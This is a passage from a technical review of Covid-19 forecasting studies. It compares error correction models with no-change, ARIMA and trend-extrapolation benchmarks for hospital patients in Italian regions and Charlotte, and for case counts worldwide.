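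However, the relation is far from constant. In Lombardy, the number of intensive-care patients it implies for a given number in hospital changed by a factor of 48. Much of the fit therefore comes from the trend, which a forecaster has to extrapolate. The fast adjustment is also partly a result of the method. In most regions, Berta and colleagues chose break dates that made the first-step residuals as small as possible. This removes slow movements from the residuals, and the movements that remain tend to disappear quickly.

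They preferred the two-step method to Johansen's because growth was falling steadily early in the epidemic, and Johansen's method tended to select a combination of levels that reproduced this decline instead of a stable relation between the two patient counts.

### Weekly errors from the first wave to the summer

To imitate real-time use, Berta and colleagues re-estimated the model each week and forecast the next seven days. They allowed no breaks with up to five weeks of data, one break with six to ten weeks, and two with more than ten. The table groups the 104 regional results by weeks of data. For each group, it gives the median ratio of the model's error to that of a no-change forecast, and the number of the model's forecasts that beat the no-change forecast.

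| Weeks of data | Constant in the relation | Trend in the relation |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 1.21 (10 of 24) | 1.33 (9 of 24) |
| 6–13 | 0.66 (36 of 48) | 0.46 (41 of 48) |
| 14–22 | 1.02 (16 of 32) | 0.79 (21 of 32) |

The forecasts were poor in the first weeks, when hospitals most need them. With two weeks of data, the model with a trend had average errors of 0.43 to 0.59 in logs in five of the six regions. An error of 0.5 in logs means forecasting about 65 per cent too many patients or 39 per cent too few. In the Lombardy study, two weeks of data left ten days to estimate eight coefficients in each equation, so large errors are unsurprising.

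From the sixth week to the thirteenth, the model with a trend had less than half the error of a no-change forecast. Patient numbers in the Italian regions were mostly falling by then, and a no-change forecast is easy to beat when a series falls steadily. A drift forecast or an autoregression might have done as well, but Berta and colleagues did not include either, so their results do not show how much the gap contributed.

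The worst ratios came when patient numbers barely changed. In Piedmont, with four weeks of data, the model with a trend missed by 0.23 in logs and had a ratio of 15.7, because the no-change forecast missed by only about 0.015. In Emilia-Romagna, with 16 weeks, the ratio was 9.5. Low patient numbers in summer also made percentage errors larger, since a few admissions could change the total by a tenth.

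Reporting problems were probably smaller in the patient counts than in case counts. Hospitals record admissions under fixed procedures, while the number of confirmed cases depends on how many people the authorities test. Late reports and wrong dates, especially around weekends, could still affect the patient counts. Berta and colleagues downloaded their data in August 2020, so the forecasts probably used some corrections that were not available when the forecast periods began.

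They also proposed a rule for predicting the date of a peak, which is to take the first day on which forecast growth turns negative and stays negative for a chosen number of days. They reported accuracy for patient numbers but not for peak dates, so their results do not test this rule.

### Hospital patients in Charlotte

Two studies from Charlotte, North Carolina, compare a VECM with a more demanding benchmark, an autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) model, which forecasts a series from its own past changes and past shocks. Both studies forecast the number of Covid-19 patients in the Atrium Health hospitals up to seven days ahead.

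In *A predictive internet-based model for COVID-19 hospitalization census*, Turk, Tran and colleagues (2021) looked for early signs of illness in 16 internet data series, including Google searches, mobility data from Apple and Facebook, and results from the hospitals' online symptom checker. They kept the two series most highly correlated with the patient count: the number of people whom the symptom checker flagged as possible cases, and searches for Covid-19 tests.

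Over 88 forecast dates from April to July 2020, the VECM had a median error of 10.5 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for ARIMA. The VECM did worse even though Turk and colleagues had given it an unfair advantage by choosing its two internet series using data up to 1 August, which included the test period.

The evidence for a long-run relation was also weak. Turk and colleagues' tests classified the patient count as I(1) and the two internet series as stationary around a trend. If that is right, no combination that includes the patient count can be stationary. Yet they estimated two long-run relations that both include it, so at least one of the test results is probably wrong. Their broader definition of cointegration, which admits trend-stationary series, does not remove this contradiction.

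The VECM did better than ARIMA at a turning point. On 26 September, it forecast a rise in patients while ARIMA forecast a fall. Patient numbers rose, and over the following week the VECM's error was 6.8 per cent, compared with 18.1 per cent for ARIMA. Searches and symptom reports had started to rise about a week before the hospital count. One week is little evidence, but the result makes sense because a univariate model will usually extend a decline until the series itself turns, while a leading series can give earlier warning.

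*Forecasting COVID-19 Hospital Census* (Nguyen, Turk and McWilliams, 2021) replaced the internet data with a more natural leading series, newly reported infections in the surrounding counties. In the summer wave, infections peaked on 10 July and hospital patients on 28 July. The VECM used seven lags and allowed for differences between days of the week. A transformation of the patient count kept the forecasts below 1,000.

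The long-run coefficient on log infections was 0.80. The adjustment coefficient for hospital patients was −0.127, which gives a gap from the long-run relationship a half-life of about five days if past changes are ignored. Infections did not respond significantly to the gap. This is favourable for forecasting hospital patients, because infections lead them and they adjust to close the gap.

The VECM was slightly more accurate than ARIMA. Over 166 forecast dates from June to November 2020, its median error was 5.9 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent for ARIMA, and its 95th percentile error was 13.4 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues do not report a significance test for the difference. Successive seven-day forecasts share most of their days, so the 166 forecasts cover only about 24 separate weeks.

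The VECM's median error fell from 10.5 to 5.9 per cent between the two studies, but this overstates the benefit of using infections. ARIMA's error also fell, from 8.3 to 6.6 per cent, so the later period was probably easier to forecast. The ratio of the VECM's error to ARIMA's improved from 1.27 to 0.89.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a change in testing could break the relation. Suppose less testing lowers reported infections by 20 per cent while the true number stays the same. Log infections fall by 0.22, so the estimated gap rises by 0.18, and the model lowers the forecast growth of hospital patients by about 2 percentage points a day. After a week, the forecast is roughly 10 per cent too low, ignoring the effects of past changes. The change in testing would not affect an ARIMA forecast, which does not use infection data.

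The model also produced 60-day projections under assumed paths for infections. In the worst-case projection, starting from January 2021, patient numbers peaked in mid-February, with an upper limit of about 850. Such projections can help hospitals plan, but their accuracy depends mainly on the assumed infections.

### How strong trend extrapolation is

Much of the quadratic trend's good reputation comes from *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*. In that paper, Coroneo, Iacone and Paccagnini (2023) compared the trend with several teams' forecasts of American deaths, collected by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They fitted the curve to the latest five weekly observations, according to a VoxEU article. No team beat it one week ahead, but some did at three and four weeks.

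The quadratic trend did much worse in Medeiros and colleagues' tests, where it lost to the autoregression in most countries at most horizons for cases. This is compatible with Coroneo and colleagues' finding that the teams could not beat the curve, which does not show that the curve was better than other simple extrapolations. Medeiros and colleagues also fitted the curve to 28 daily observations of a cumulative count, and a curve that misses the latest value is at a serious disadvantage one day ahead. Starting the forecast from the latest observation would have been an easy improvement.

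Doornik, Castle and Hendry used a more flexible trend, separating reported counts into a trend, a seasonal pattern and irregular noise to produce regular forecasts for many countries. Medeiros and colleagues cite that method's errors for cases as 0.4 to 2.1 per cent one day ahead and 1.7 to 7.6 per cent four days ahead, and note that their own errors are lower. However, the two sets of errors cover different countries and dates. Medeiros and colleagues' tests continue into 2021, when cumulative totals were much larger and percentage errors correspondingly smaller.

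Krymova, Béjar and colleagues (2021), in *Trend estimation and short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases and deaths worldwide*, tested a trend method on new cases. They remove the weekly reporting pattern and outliers, then extend the trend's latest slope for a week. They extend a rising trend as a straight line in the case counts and a falling one as a straight line in their logarithms. This keeps rising forecasts from growing exponentially and falling ones from dropping below zero.

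In a comparison on the European Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collects weekly forecasts from many teams, the trend method ranked among the best three of seven methods in 25 of 31 countries between April and December 2021. The other methods included epidemiological models and a combined forecast from all the teams. The trend method did about as well as the combined forecast and an ARIMA model on a score that rewards narrow but accurate intervals.

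The forecast hubs' benchmark assumes that next week will have as many new cases as this week. In a separate test on 80 countries with fairly regular reporting, the trend method had a lower mean absolute error than this benchmark in 72. For the United States, its error was 25 per cent lower. Krymova and colleagues point out that only six of 23 methods reduced the error by more than 20 per cent in a US comparison by Cramer and co-authors, although that comparison covered horizons of up to four weeks.

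The trend method did worse than the no-change benchmark mainly during long plateaus and when the epidemic changed direction quickly. It did better when the trend was rising or falling by more than 3 per cent. The error correction forecasts for Lombardy also did badly once patient numbers stopped changing.

Krymova and colleagues made each forecast from the data available on that date and judged it against later, corrected figures. This makes the test harder because countries often report late and then add the backlog on a single day, and some corrections produce negative daily counts. A model that uses several countries is exposed to these problems in every series. An error in a leading country's data enters the forecast through both the error correction term and that country's latest changes.

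Krymova and colleagues' handling of deaths raises a more basic doubt about error correction. Some forecasters predict deaths from earlier cases, and Medeiros and colleagues' best results rely on this relation. Krymova and colleagues instead extrapolated from the trend in deaths alone, because the link between cases and deaths differed between places and sometimes changed within a short time.
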